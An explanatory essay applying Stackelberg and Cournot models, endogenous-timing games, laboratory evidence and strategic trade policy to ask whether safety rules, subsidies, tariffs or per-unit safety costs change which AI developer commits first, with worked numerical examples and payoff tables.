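# Whether binding safety rules change which AI developer commits first

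## What does it mean for an AI developer to move first?

In economics, a firm moves first when it makes a choice that it cannot take back and a rival sees that choice before making its own. The firm that commits is the leader, and the firm that responds is the follower. Heinrich von Stackelberg described this kind of competition in 1934, and it is now called Stackelberg competition. In a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision. Much of the theory of first movers compares what each firm earns when one of them leads with what each earns when neither does.

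Two AI developers fit the pattern reasonably well. Suppose they sell access to similar models, and each decides how much computing capacity to provide and how much to spend on safety. A regulator can require safety spending, set a legal minimum for safety, pay a subsidy, or tax a foreign service. Because rules like these bind the developers to something, a developer may no longer need to bind itself, or may lose the chance to. So a safety rule could change which developer commits first, even if the regulator didn't intend it.

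In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. As *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts, the heads of rival firms, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Voicing support is easy, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from an objection raised inside the industry, that a lab that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Whether that objection is right depends a good deal on what the lab would be first or second to do.

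### First at what?

In everyday use, moving first means launching first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance as a way of regulating frontier AI, describes strong first-mover dynamics among the developers of the most capable models, and argues that these dynamics drive research spending higher than it would be without such fierce competition. But a launch date is a weak commitment, because a developer that launches in March can double or halve its service in June, and its rival knows this.

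A developer can also move first by committing to a scale of deployment before its rivals do. It might sign contracts that oblige it to serve a certain volume for years, so that any rival has to plan around that volume. This is what moving first means in Stackelberg's model. It has little to do with release dates, so the second company to launch may well be the first to commit to a scale.

Finally, a developer can be first to commit to a safety level, meaning a fixed amount of safety spending or a standard that its models must meet. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a language model provider that chooses its safety investment first. Firms that build products on the language model then bargain with the provider over access fees, make their own safety investments, and decide how much to produce, in that order. These firms are the provider's customers, not its rivals,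 so the paper does not settle how two competing developers would behave, but it does show how an early safety choice affects later decisions. A developer also moves first if it visibly commits to a small safety budget.

Rivals can observe a developer's scale more easily than its investment in safety. They can roughly count data centres, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that safety investment is hard to disentangle from improvements in product quality. For example, a chatbot that stops giving bad legal advice is both safer and a better product. A rival who notices the improvement learns little about how much the developer spent on safety or whether it will keep spending. This raises the separate problem of whether committing first still benefits a developer when nobody can see the commitment.

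### What turns a choice into a commitment

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the two standard requirements for a leader, which are that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the leader's commitment before moving. Announcing a plan does not make a developer the leader if it would gain by abandoning the plan later, because the other side will expect it to do so.

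The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out why anyone would want to be in this position. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes tactics based on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying he will pay no more than $16,000 achieves nothing, because the seller knows he would go higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay at most $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, and the seller, who can see the bet, must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making himself worse off in every case except the one he wants. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he thought of this as "the idea of commitment" and hit on it as a graduate student, while reading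 reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than the book itself.

Schelling noted that such devices are fragile. The seller could undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Contracts between developers and their suppliers have the same weakness if both sides would rather cancel them. In Schelling's account, a public declaration can also bind, but only if everyone would notice the speaker going back on it and the speaker would suffer an intolerable loss of prestige or bargaining reputation. By that test, Amodei's call falls somewhere between talk and commitment, because reversing himself would hurt his reputation, but no outsider can say how much.

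Law is a firmer basis for commitment. Schelling observed that American negotiators with a free hand may end up conceding because their partners expect them to. If a statute constrains them and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change it, their position is firm and the other side can see that. This is the main reason to suspect that a regulator could affect the contest between developers.

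### A worked example with quantities

Some numbers make the value of commitment concrete. Let two developers, A and B, each choose how much AI service to sell. Price equals 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If A sells *a* and B sells *b*, A's profit is

*a* × (120 − *a* − *b*).

A's best response is the output that earns A the most, given what B does. A should expand until one more unit adds nothing to profit, which happens when 120 − 2*a* − *b* = 0, or

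*a* = 60 − *b*/2.

B's best response has the same form, *b* = 60 − *a*/2. In Cournot competition, the developers choose simultaneously, so neither sees the other's choice. The only stable outcome is where both equations hold, with each developer producing 40. Total output is 80, the price is 40, and each developer earns 1,600.

Now let A commit first, with B watching. Whatever A picks, B will answer with 60 − *a*/2. A can work this out in advance. Substituting B's answer into the price gives 120 − *a* − (60 − *a*/2), which is 60 − *a*/2, so A's profit is

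*a* × (60 − *a*/2).

A's profit is highest at *a* = 60. B then sells 30, the price falls to 30, and the developers earn 1,800 and 900. This is Stackelberg competition. Compared with simultaneous play, A earns 200 more and B earns 700 less. A developer loses more by following than it gains by leading, so in this model it is not irrational for an executive to worry about falling behind.

Once B has settled on 30, the leader, A, would do best by selling 45 (60 − 15) rather than 60. The price would then be 45 and A would earn 2,025, which is 225 more than it earns at 60. A would therefore like to cut back after B has moved. If A can do so, B will not believe an announcement of 60, and will instead expect 45 and sell 37.5. Against 37.5, A would prefer 41.25, and repeating this reasoning brings both firms back to 40. A earns its extra 200 only because it cannot cut back after B has moved.

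Whether the rival can see the commitment matters just as much. If A locks in 60 but B cannot see it and still sells 40, the price drops to 20 and A earns 1,200, less than the 1,600 it could have earned without committing.

### Commitment in part

Real developers rarely bind themselves to an exact output. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) studies cases between Cournot and Stackelberg competition. In its model, the leader first publicly restricts itself to a set of actions. Both firms then choose at the same time, the leader from within its set. The result is Stackelberg competition if the set contains a single output, and Cournot competition if it contains every possible output, because the leader has then promised nothing.

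Suppose A builds enough data centres to sell 60. A can leave machines idle, so it has only ruled out selling more than 60. It can still sell 40, and the two firms end up at 40 each as before. If a contract instead obliges A to deliver *at least* 60, A would still like to retreat to 45 but can't, so it collects the full 1,800. Big construction plans are therefore less of a commitment than they look unless something also stops the developer from leaving the capacity unused.

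*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a leader with full commitment gets equilibrium payoffs at least as high as it would if both players moved simultaneously, since it could always commit to its simultaneous-play choice. With partial commitment, this guarantee can fail. Bizzotto and colleagues find that the leader earns at least its lowest Cournot profit when its options divide its possible outputs into intervals, but may earn less when those options are more irregular. A developer whose options for binding itself are irregular might therefore do better without them.

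AI developers post prices, so it is also fair to ask whether they choose quantities at all. Kreps and Scheinkman partly address this in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*. In their model, two firms first decide how much to produce, these amounts become public, and only then do the firms compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the outcome is the same as in Cournot competition. The quantity example is therefore a sensible guide where computing capacity is scarce and slow to build, but a poor one where capacity is plentiful. In *Power Couple?* (2026), which studies AI growth and investment in renewable energy, two developers instead choose the capabilities of their models first and their prices afterwards.

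### When following is better

A profits from leading in the quantity example because each extra unit it sells makes B want to sell half a unit less. Choices are strategic substitutes when more by one firm makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements when more by one firm makes the other want to do more. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly*, which defines more aggressive play as a higher quantity or a lower price. Choices are substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm lowers what its competitor would gain from being a little more aggressive too, and complements if it raises that gain.

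Prices are often complements, and a second example shows how much changes. Let the two developers sell similar but not identical services, and let each set a price. Each one sells 120 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, again at no cost. If A charges *p* and B charges *r*, A earns *p* × (120 − 2*p* + *r*), and A's best response is

*p* = 30 + *r*/4.

When B raises its price by 4, A wants to raise its own by 1. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 40, sells 80 units and earns 3,200.

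If A sets its price *p* first, it knows that B will charge 30 + *p*/4. A's profit is then *p* × (150 − 1.75*p*), which is highest at a price of about 42.86. B responds with a price of about 40.71. A earns about 3,214 and B about 3,315. Both earn more than in simultaneous play, but the follower gains 115 and the leader only 14.

van Damme and Hurkens (2001), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, explain why this happens with identical firms. The leader raises its price above the simultaneous level because it knows the rival will partly follow. The rival does follow, but not all the way. If B had simply matched A's 42.86, each would have earned about 3,306. B does better still by undercutting slightly and taking some of A's customers, and that undercutting is what pulls A down to 3,214. The leader holds up the price and the follower enjoys it. Schelling had noticed the same thing decades earlier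 when he wrote that price leadership may be an "unprofitable distinction" which small firms evade and the large firm has to assume.

The price leader also needs commitment. Once B has chosen a price of 40.71, A would rather lower its own to about 40.18, though it would gain only about 14 more. Both the gain from cutting its price and the gain from committing not to are much smaller than in the quantity example.

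| | Each firm in simultaneous play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity example: output | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Quantity example: profit | 1,600 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Price example: price | 40 | 42.86 | 40.71 |
| Price example: profit | 3,200 | 3,214 | 3,315 |

A firm's role preference is its ranking of leading, following and simultaneous play by profit. In the quantity example, each firm prefers to lead, then to play simultaneously, then to follow. In the price example, each prefers to follow, then to lead, then to play simultaneously. The follower therefore does worst in the first example and best in the second. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) proves that this pattern extends beyond these examples. Under fairly general conditions, when two firms are identical, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned in simultaneous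 play. Firms that differ slightly keep the same preferences, as van Damme and Hurkens note for prices, but large differences can change them. The ranking also doesn't determine how two firms that want the same role settle who gets it.

Bulow and colleagues point out that competition on either quantity or price can make firms' choices strategic substitutes or strategic complements, depending on demand. The pattern is even less certain for safety spending. If customers notice accidents, one developer's investment may push the other to match it, which would make safety a strategic complement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will induce considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but not for catastrophic risks, which are so rare and uncertain that guarding against them gives a developer no reliable competitive advantage. If one developer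 commits first to preventing catastrophes, its rival may therefore have no commercial reason to respond.

### What the regulator can do

A regulator's instruments differ mainly in whether they change a developer's best response. A per-unit burden is a regulatory cost that grows with output, such as a mandatory check on every query, and it makes a developer want to sell less whatever its rival does. A lump-sum burden, such as a fixed annual audit, costs the same at any output, so it lowers profit but doesn't change the developer's best response unless it drives the developer out of the market. Tsoy's model has a similar contrast between charges set by a private provider. Customers produce less when the provider charges them by the token (the small chunk of text used to measure language model use), while a flat subscription charge doesn't change their output.

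A safety floor is a legal minimum for safety investment or for a product's level of safety. Tsoy models everyday failures, such as toxic or unqualified answers, rather than catastrophes, and finds that floors raise safety investment but that strict floors cut profits and may cause the provider to leave the market. A subsidy is a payment to a developer. If it grows with output, it has the opposite effect of a per-unit burden and makes the developer want to sell more. A tariff is a tax on what a foreign developer sells in the regulator's market, so it raises only that developer's costs.

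## Without regulation, would either developer choose to commit first?

In the quantity example, A led and B followed only because the example gave them those roles. Stackelberg's model also takes the order of moves as given, and each firm's choice is derived from that order. Two developers that can choose when to commit face a harder problem, because both may want the same role.

Economists began by asking which role a firm would pick. As Balboa, Daughety and Reinganum (2001), in *Market Structure and the Demand for Free Trade*, recount, Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that leading is an advantage when choices are strategic substitutes and a disadvantage when they are strategic complements. Dowrick (1986), in *von Stackelberg and Cournot Duopoly*, added simultaneous play to the comparison and found that firms rank the roles as in the quantity example when choices are substitutes, and as in the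 price example when they are complements. (Balboa and colleagues also find that subsidies can reverse a firm's preferences.)

Dowrick's main concern was whether two firms could agree on which one leads and which one follows, and mostly they can't. If their best responses slope downward, each wants to lead. If their best responses slope upward and their profits are similar, each wants the other to lead.

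### Choosing a date

Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, a working paper published in a journal in 1990, addressed the disagreement by making timing part of the game. In one of their two versions, the announcement game, each firm announces "early" or "late" without knowing the other's announcement, and must keep to it. Both announcements then become public, and the firms choose their quantities in the announced order. If one says early and the other late, the early firm leads. If both say the same, they choose simultaneously, as in Cournot competition.

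The profits from the quantity example fill in the table.

| | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| **A early** | A 1,600, B 1,600 | A 1,800, B 900 |
| **A late** | A 900, B 1,800 | A 1,600, B 1,600 |

If B goes early, A earns 1,600 by going early too and 900 by waiting. If B goes late, A earns 1,800 by going early and 1,600 by waiting. Going early is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go early, each sells 40, and neither leads. They would also earn 1,600 each if both went late, but then either one could earn 1,800 by switching to early.

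In the price example, by contrast, each developer does better by doing the opposite of what the other does. If B sets its price early, A earns 3,315 by waiting and 3,200 by also going early. If B waits, A earns 3,214 by going early and 3,200 by waiting. There are therefore two equilibria with a leader, one led by A and one by B. In a third equilibrium, each developer chooses at random and goes early about 11% of the time. Both then wait about four times out of five, in which case neither gets the benefit of having a leader.

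### Quantity competition with a leader

Amir and Grilo (1999), in *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium*, looked for minimal conditions on demand and costs that lead firms competing on quantity to move simultaneously or sequentially. They found that simultaneous play predominates, but that sequential play is natural under conditions they call "robust but restrictive".

Whether either developer would commit first depends on the slopes of their best responses. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, prove a general result for the announcement game, assuming that simultaneous play and each leader-follower order have a single equilibrium. In quantity competition, where each firm loses when the other expands, the firms move simultaneously if both best responses slope downward at the simultaneous outcome. If both slope upward there,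 one firm leads and the other follows, and either could lead. If only one slopes upward, the firm with that best response follows and the other leads.

With no production costs, best responses slope upward if each extra unit takes a smaller percentage off the price as total output grows. The running example has the opposite property. One more unit lowers the price by 1% when total output is 20, and by 2.5% when it is 80. Suppose demand instead follows

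price = 69,120,000 / (total output + 40)³.

The large constant is there to keep the simultaneous outcome the same as before, with each developer selling 40 at a price of 40 and earning 1,600. But A's best response is now

*a* = 20 + *b*/2,

so A wants to sell more when B sells more. If A leads, it cuts its output to 20, knowing that B will partly copy it. B sells 30 and the price rises to about 95. A earns about 1,896 and B about 2,844. Both do better than in simultaneous play and the follower does best, just as in the price example. In the announcement game, one of them would go early and the other late.

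Demand looks like this when a few customers would pay a great deal and many others would pay very little. Some AI services may have customers like that, but showing that best responses slope upward would require evidence about the actual demand curve, and production costs weaken the effect. Simultaneous play is the safer assumption for developers competing on quantity in the announcement game.

### Committing without seeing the rival

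The announcement game assumes that a developer can bind itself to a date before it has decided on a scale. This is a bit odd, since a developer usually shows that it is moving early by committing to something. Hamilton and Slutsky's other version, the action-commitment game, works this way. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) describes a game with two periods, in which a firm can move in the first only by fixing its quantity, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits sees what its rival fixed, or that its rival also waited, and then chooses its own quantity. This is closer to the position of a developer that signs a long contract to supply computing services without knowing what its competitors are signing that month.

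In the quantity example, the action-commitment game has two leader-follower equilibria. In one, A fixes 60 and B waits and then sells 30. In the other, they swap roles. The first is stable because, if B waits, A earns 1,800 by fixing 60 but only 1,600 by waiting too, and once A has fixed 60, B can't earn more than the 900 it gets by selling 30.

There is also an equilibrium in which both developers fix 40 in the first period, but fixing 40 is weakly dominated by waiting, meaning that waiting is never worse and is sometimes better. If the rival waits or fixes 40, a developer earns 1,600 whether it waits or fixes 40. If the rival fixes 60, a developer that waited can sell 30 and earn 900, while one that fixed 40 earns 800. Hamilton and Slutsky exclude weakly dominated choices, which leaves only the two leader-follower equilibria.

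The announcement game predicts that neither developer leads, and the action-commitment game predicts that one does. But the action-commitment game doesn't determine which, because A and B are identical and the rules favour neither. If both fix 60, total output is 120, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing. Compared with waiting, fixing 60 earns A 200 more if B waits and 900 less if B also fixes 60. If those are B's only options, A should fix 60 only if it puts the chance of B doing the same below 2 in 11, or about 18%. That is a demanding condition when B has the same reasons to commit. When costs differ, van Damme and Hurkens pick the lower-cost firm as leader using risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is less risky to play.

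Having more developers doesn't make them commit one after another either. Huck and colleagues cite a result by Matsumura that in the action-commitment game with more than two firms and more than two production periods, at most one firm waits beyond the first period. With five developers, then, at least four would commit in the first period.

Both games also assume that everyone knows the demand curve, which is a strong assumption for AI services. In Gal-Or (1987), *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, the firms have private information about demand, and the leader's output reveals what it knows. The leader therefore sells less to make demand look weak, but the follower can still work out the truth unless the leader's information is worthless. The follower earns more than the leader in a wide range of cases, even though the firms compete on quantity. Balboa and colleagues describe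 an earlier model by Daughety and Reinganum in which information is costly and identical firms end up in different roles. One firm pays to learn about the market and leads, while the other learns by watching the leader. A developer that is unsure how much AI its customers will buy could reasonably let a rival commit first and learn from the rival's choice.

### Leadership in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues tested the action-commitment game on 70 students at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1998 and published the results in 2002. Their market is the running example at one-fifth the size. Price was 30 minus total output and each unit cost 6, so the simultaneous quantity was 8, the leader's was 12 and the follower's was 6. The profits were 64, 72 and 36, respectively. Thirty of the students played 30 rounds, choosing whole-number quantities from 3 to 15 against a randomly chosen opponent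 each time.

Only 24 of 445 markets (5.4%) ended in one of the predicted leader-follower equilibria. The students often moved early, doing so 61% of the time, but only 53 of their 543 early commitments were to the leader's quantity of 12. They chose 8 and 10 far more often. Both firms sold 8 in 14.4% of markets, the most common outcome that the researchers could classify.

The followers' behavior was a major reason for this. In theory, a follower sells half a unit less for each extra unit the leader sells. In the second half of the sessions, followers sold on average 0.44 units more for each extra unit the leader sold. They punished leaders who took a large share and rewarded those who held back. On the researchers' fitted line, a leader that fixed 12 would face a follower selling about 9.9 instead of 6, and would earn about 25 instead of 72. The best quantity to commit to against such followers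 is about 6.7, which is less than the simultaneous quantity. In effect, the followers had turned strategic substitutes into strategic complements. One student first fixed 12, got discouraged, and fixed 8 in each of the last ten rounds.

The other 40 students played a simpler version with only three quantities (6, 8 and 12) for ten rounds. Leader-follower equilibria made up 5% of outcomes, and both firms sold 8 in 45%. The students clearly understood this version and rarely clashed by committing to incompatible quantities, so confusion and poor coordination can't fully explain these results. Huck and colleagues conclude that the students preferred equal outcomes to unequal ones.

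Perhaps identical firms are simply the wrong test, because neither has a better claim to lead. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), in *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, gave one firm a cost of 6 per unit and the other a cost of 8. The theory now picks out the low-cost firm as leader, selling 13 to its rival's 5. In simultaneous play they would sell 9 and 7. Thirty participants played this game for 20 rounds, giving 300 markets. (Another 30 played an ordinary Cournot game for comparison.)

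| Who committed early | Markets out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Low-cost firm only | 94 |
| High-cost firm only | 53 |
| Both | 107 |
| Neither | 46 |

The low-cost firm committed early more often than the high-cost firm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When it committed early, it didn't behave like a leader. Its average quantity was 8.99, almost exactly the simultaneous quantity of 9, and it chose the leader's quantity of 13 in only 16 of 201 early commitments. In about half of the markets one firm moved before the other, but their quantities were not those of a leader and a follower.

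Punishment explains less here, because most followers responded roughly as the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that the students had little to gain by waiting. When both firms committed early, a student who had waited and given the best response would have earned 12.5% more, or about 35 pence. They doubt this is a full explanation, though, because players in ordinary Cournot experiments usually settle close to the equilibrium even when mistakes cost them little.

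The announcement game should be easier to play correctly, because going early is better whatever the rival does. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, ran it with 70 students at Royal Holloway, using the same market as the Berlin experiment. Among the 50 students who met a random opponent each round, the share choosing early rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten, still well below the predicted 100%.

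The students held back for two reasons. First, followers again sold more than their best response, so in the last ten rounds leaders earned an average of 48.7, while firms that moved simultaneously earned about 56. A firm therefore had no reason to go early if its rival was going to wait. Second, some students said afterwards that they waited to see the other firm's output before choosing their own. They seem to have valued this information, even though in theory it leaves them with half the leader's profit.

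The remaining 20 students played the same opponent for all 30 rounds and chose early only about half the time throughout. In the last ten rounds, firms in markets where both waited earned 61.9 on average, compared with 41.0 where both went early. The researchers suggest that players waited to signal that they wouldn't try to exploit their opponent, which made it easier for both to restrict output. The evidence is weak because there were only ten pairs and they differed a lot. But this treatment may be the most relevant to frontier AI, where the same few companies face each other year after year.

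Delay was even more common when firms competed on price. In *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (Fonseca, 2019), the leader-follower equilibrium selected by risk dominance was better for both firms than simultaneous play, but the most common outcome was for both to wait. Fonseca suggests that participants may have waited to reduce their uncertainty about what the other firm would do.

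A dislike of unequal profits can explain why followers punish leaders, but it can't explain all this waiting. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) instead explain the Berlin results by suggesting that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. With a realistic number of steps, their model has no leader-follower equilibria. It produces Cournot outcomes, sometimes after a delay, and first movers who commit to a quantity between the simultaneous and full leader quantities, as the many students who fixed 10 did.

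How far these results carry over to AI companies is debatable. A board with billions at stake will think harder than a student playing for a few pounds, and shareholders may not care whether a rival earns twice as much. If followers only maximise profit, large commitments pay off again. But companies will meet the same rival again, which gives them a reason to punish that randomly matched students lacked. Punishing also reduces the follower's own profit only slightly. In the Berlin market, when a leader sells 10 units, a follower that sells one unit more than its best response loses 1 in profit and reduces the leader's profit by 10.

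### Is the largest developer the leader?

Having the most customers or the newest model is poor evidence that an AI company is the leader. Suppose that in the quantity example B has a cost of 30 per unit and A still has none. In simultaneous play, A sells 50 units and B sells 20. This is a bigger gap than between the leader and follower in the original example, but neither company has led, and A sells more only because its costs are lower.

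An early launch doesn't show leadership either. Showing leadership would require evidence that the developer had committed to a larger scale than it would otherwise have chosen, and that a rival had seen this and cut back. Announcing an even bigger data centre in response to a rival's huge one is the opposite of cutting back.

For developers that compete on quantity, it therefore makes sense to judge a safety rule against simultaneous play unless there is specific evidence of a leader. In the running example, each developer produces 40 units under simultaneous play. If a rule moves them to 60 and 30, it has created a leader, and the developer left with 30 has lost 700 in profit because of the rule. Someone who assumed that A was already the leader would start from 60 and 30 and see no change.

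## Can a regulator's commitment stand in for a developer's own?

In the quantity example, each developer wants to sell 60 while the other sells 30, but neither can convince the other that it will sell 60. In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer published a model in which a government solves this problem for one firm. Two firms from different countries sell the same product in a third country. Before the firms choose how much to produce, one government sets a subsidy for each unit its firm exports. Nobody in the two producing countries buys the product, so this government cares only about its firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

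In *Strategic Trade Policy*, Brander (1995) surveys the research that grew out of this model. He defines strategic trade policy as "trade policy that conditions or alters a strategic relationship between firms", and notes that environmental policy and industrial standards can have the same effect. Safety rules could therefore also condition or alter the strategic relationship between AI developers, even if their purpose is unrelated to trade.

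### How a subsidy produces a leader

Suppose A's government pays A an amount *s* for each unit it sells. A's best response becomes

*a* = 60 + *s*/2 − *b*/2,

while B's is still *b* = 60 − *a*/2. The developers choose simultaneously, so the outcome is where both equations hold. A sells 40 + 2*s*/3, B sells 40 − *s*/3, and the price is also 40 − *s*/3.

The subsidy adds as much to A's profit as it costs the treasury, so the two cancel out for the country as a whole. What remains is A's output times the price:

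(40 + 2*s*/3) × (40 − *s*/3).

The country's gain, which is A's profit minus the subsidy, is highest when the subsidy *s* is 30 per unit. A then sells 60 units, B sells 30, and the price is 30, exactly as if A had been the leader. A earns 3,600, of which 1,800 is subsidy, so the country gains 1,800, compared with 1,600 without a subsidy. B's profit falls from 1,600 to 900.

Firm A's government moved first, and then A and firm B chose their outputs at the same time. In Brander's account, the government converts its first-mover advantage into an equivalent one for A.

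The subsidy works because it removes A's incentive to cut back to 45 once B has settled on 30. With a subsidy of 30, A's best response to B's 30 is 60. B can work this out from the subsidy alone, without seeing A's contracts or data centres. A published law may therefore be easier for a rival to observe than anything A could do itself.

But the temptation passes to the government. If the government could cancel the subsidy once B had settled on 30, A would cut back to 45 and the country would earn 2,025 instead of 1,800. If B expects this, the subsidy achieves nothing. Brander writes that most observers find it plausible that governments are better at committing than firms, but warns that the reverse is sometimes true. A subsidy written into a statute for ten years is a firmer commitment than one that a legislature must renew in every budget. The government must also act before the developers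 do, because a subsidy has quite different effects if developers can influence it by moving first.

The form of the payment also matters. A fixed grant of 1,800 would leave A selling 40, just as a lump-sum burden would, but a grant can change whether a firm enters a market at all. The economist Paul Krugman popularised an example in which two firms each lose $10 million if both enter a market, while a firm that enters alone earns $50 million. If the home government promises its firm $20 million for entering, that firm makes money whether or not its rival enters, so the rival, seeing this, stays out. The home firm earns the $50 million, and the $20 million is only a transfer from taxpayers to the firm.

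### Tariffs and safety costs

A tariff on B also raises A's output, but it doesn't make A a leader. A tariff applies only to sales in A's own country, so suppose now that both developers sell there and that demand is the same as before. A tariff of 15 per unit reduces B's output from 40 to 30, which is what a follower would sell. A's best response to 30 is still 45, so A sells 45. Getting A to sell 60 would take a tariff of 60, at which point B would sell nothing and A would have a monopoly.

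A would prefer the tariff to leading because A would earn 2,025 instead of 1,800. B earns 900 either way. Customers are worse off with the tariff, which cuts total output from 80 to 75 and raises the price to 45, whereas A's leading raises output to 90 and lowers the price to 30.

A per-unit safety cost on A alone has the opposite effect. Suppose A's government requires checks that cost A 15 per unit sold, while B's government requires nothing. A sells 30, B sells 45, and their profits are 900 and 2,025. A now has a follower's output and profit, even though B hasn't committed to anything. B hasn't become a leader, though, because a leader would sell 60.

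| Policy | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Subsidy of 30 to A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 3,600 (1,800 without the subsidy) | 900 |
| Tariff of 15 on B | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 900 |
| Safety cost of 15 on A | 30 | 45 | 45 | 900 | 2,025 |

Of these policies, only the subsidy reproduces the leader's outcome. This is a problem for a safety regulator, whose usual tools raise costs. If developers compete on quantity, a rule that raises the home developer's costs commits it to selling less, and its rival responds by selling more.

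Quotas work differently. Balboa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a limit on a foreign firm's exports makes the home firm a price leader.

### When developers compete on price

The case for a subsidy depends on the developers competing on quantity. Eaton and Grossman's *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986) found that a subsidy is often the best policy when firms choose quantities, but a tax is generally best when they choose prices.

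The price example shows why. A would like B to believe that it will charge the leader's price of about 42.86 instead of 40. Suppose A must pay a charge of *k* for each unit it sells. Its best response to B's price *r* becomes

*p* = 30 + *r*/4 + *k*/2.

B's best response is still *r* = 30 + *p*/4, so with a charge of *k*, A's price is 40 + 8*k*/15. A charge of about 5.36 raises A's price to 42.86. B then sets its price at 40.71, as a follower would, and A sells 75 units.

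Brander describes the two cases as a threat and a promise. A firm that competes on quantity wants to threaten its rival with a large output, and a subsidy makes the threat credible. When firms compete on price, a firm wants to promise its rival a high price, and a tax makes that promise credible.

A's profit depends heavily on what happens to the money from the charge, which totals about 402. If the charge is a tax, A keeps about 2,813 and the treasury collects the 402. Their combined total of about 3,214 equals the price leader's profit and is only 14 more than the 3,200 that A earned in simultaneous play.

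If A must instead spend the 402 on safety, it still keeps about 2,813, but the treasury gets nothing. Higher prices offset only 14 of the 402, so A is about 388 worse off than it was without the rule, and the spending must be worth at least that much to the country to justify the rule. It may well be if it prevents serious accidents, but then preventing accidents is the reason for the rule, and the effect on competition adds very little. B does best, since it earns about 3,315 without spending anything.

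Eaton and Grossman explain both results by showing that the best policy depends on the difference between how foreign firms actually respond to the home firm and how the home firm expects them to respond. When A and B choose simultaneously, A takes B's choice as given and so ignores how B would respond to a change in A's plans. The government's policy makes up for this. If the home firm's expectations are correct, the best policy is free trade, with no subsidy or tax.

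A government's commitment can replace a developer's own, but it adds nothing when the developer has already made one. If A leads in the quantity example and receives a subsidy of *s* per unit, it sells 60 + *s*, and the country's gain is (3,600 − *s*²)/2, which any subsidy or tax lowers. Balboa and colleagues find that a government whose firm leads on quantity does best not to intervene, whatever the other government does.

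A government that misjudges how firms compete can leave its country worse off. If it paid the subsidy of 30 to developer A in the price example, A would cut its price to 24 and B would cut its own to 36. A's profit, excluding the subsidy, would fall from 3,200 to 2,592, a loss of 19%. If the developers compete on quantity instead, the same subsidy gains the country only 12.5%. The subsidy would therefore be a poor bet for a government that thought the two cases equally likely.

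Research subsidies may be a safer choice than export subsidies. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, modelled governments that support research instead of exports. The governments set their subsidies, the firms then choose how much to spend on research that lowers their costs, and finally the firms compete on quantity. In this model, a research subsidy benefits the country that grants it because the firms' research choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm does more research, its rival does less. Brander reports that Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger later found that this holds even if the firms go on to compete on price, as long as research lowers average costs without changing how much they vary. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also left research subsidies unrestricted, although it banned export subsidies.

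For AI, this argument covers research that makes models cheaper to build or run, and covers safety research only where it also lowers costs. A government that funds both kinds could therefore strengthen its developer's position against a rival mainly through its non-safety funding.

### When both governments act

B's government can pay a subsidy too. In the quantity example, the best subsidy for A's country is 30 minus a quarter of what B's government pays, and vice versa, so both subsidies are best when each government pays 24. Each developer then sells 48 at a price of 24, and each country gains 1,152 after paying for the subsidy, compared with 1,600 if neither government paid one.

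The table shows what each country gains if its government can pay either 24 or nothing.

| | B's government pays nothing | B's government pays 24 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's government pays nothing** | A 1,600, B 1,600 | A 1,024, B 1,792 |
| **A's government pays 24** | A 1,792, B 1,024 | A 1,152, B 1,152 |

The governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by paying a subsidy, whatever the other does, but when both pay, both end up worse off than if neither had. Taxpayers bear the loss. Each developer earns 2,304 instead of the 1,600 it would earn without subsidies, and customers in the third country pay 24 instead of 40. Both developers therefore have a reason to lobby for a subsidy race that hurts their own countries.

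Each government has committed its developer to sell more, so the two commitments cancel out, and the developers end up the same size with neither as the leader. A government that hopes to create a national leader has to assume that the other government won't make the same commitment.

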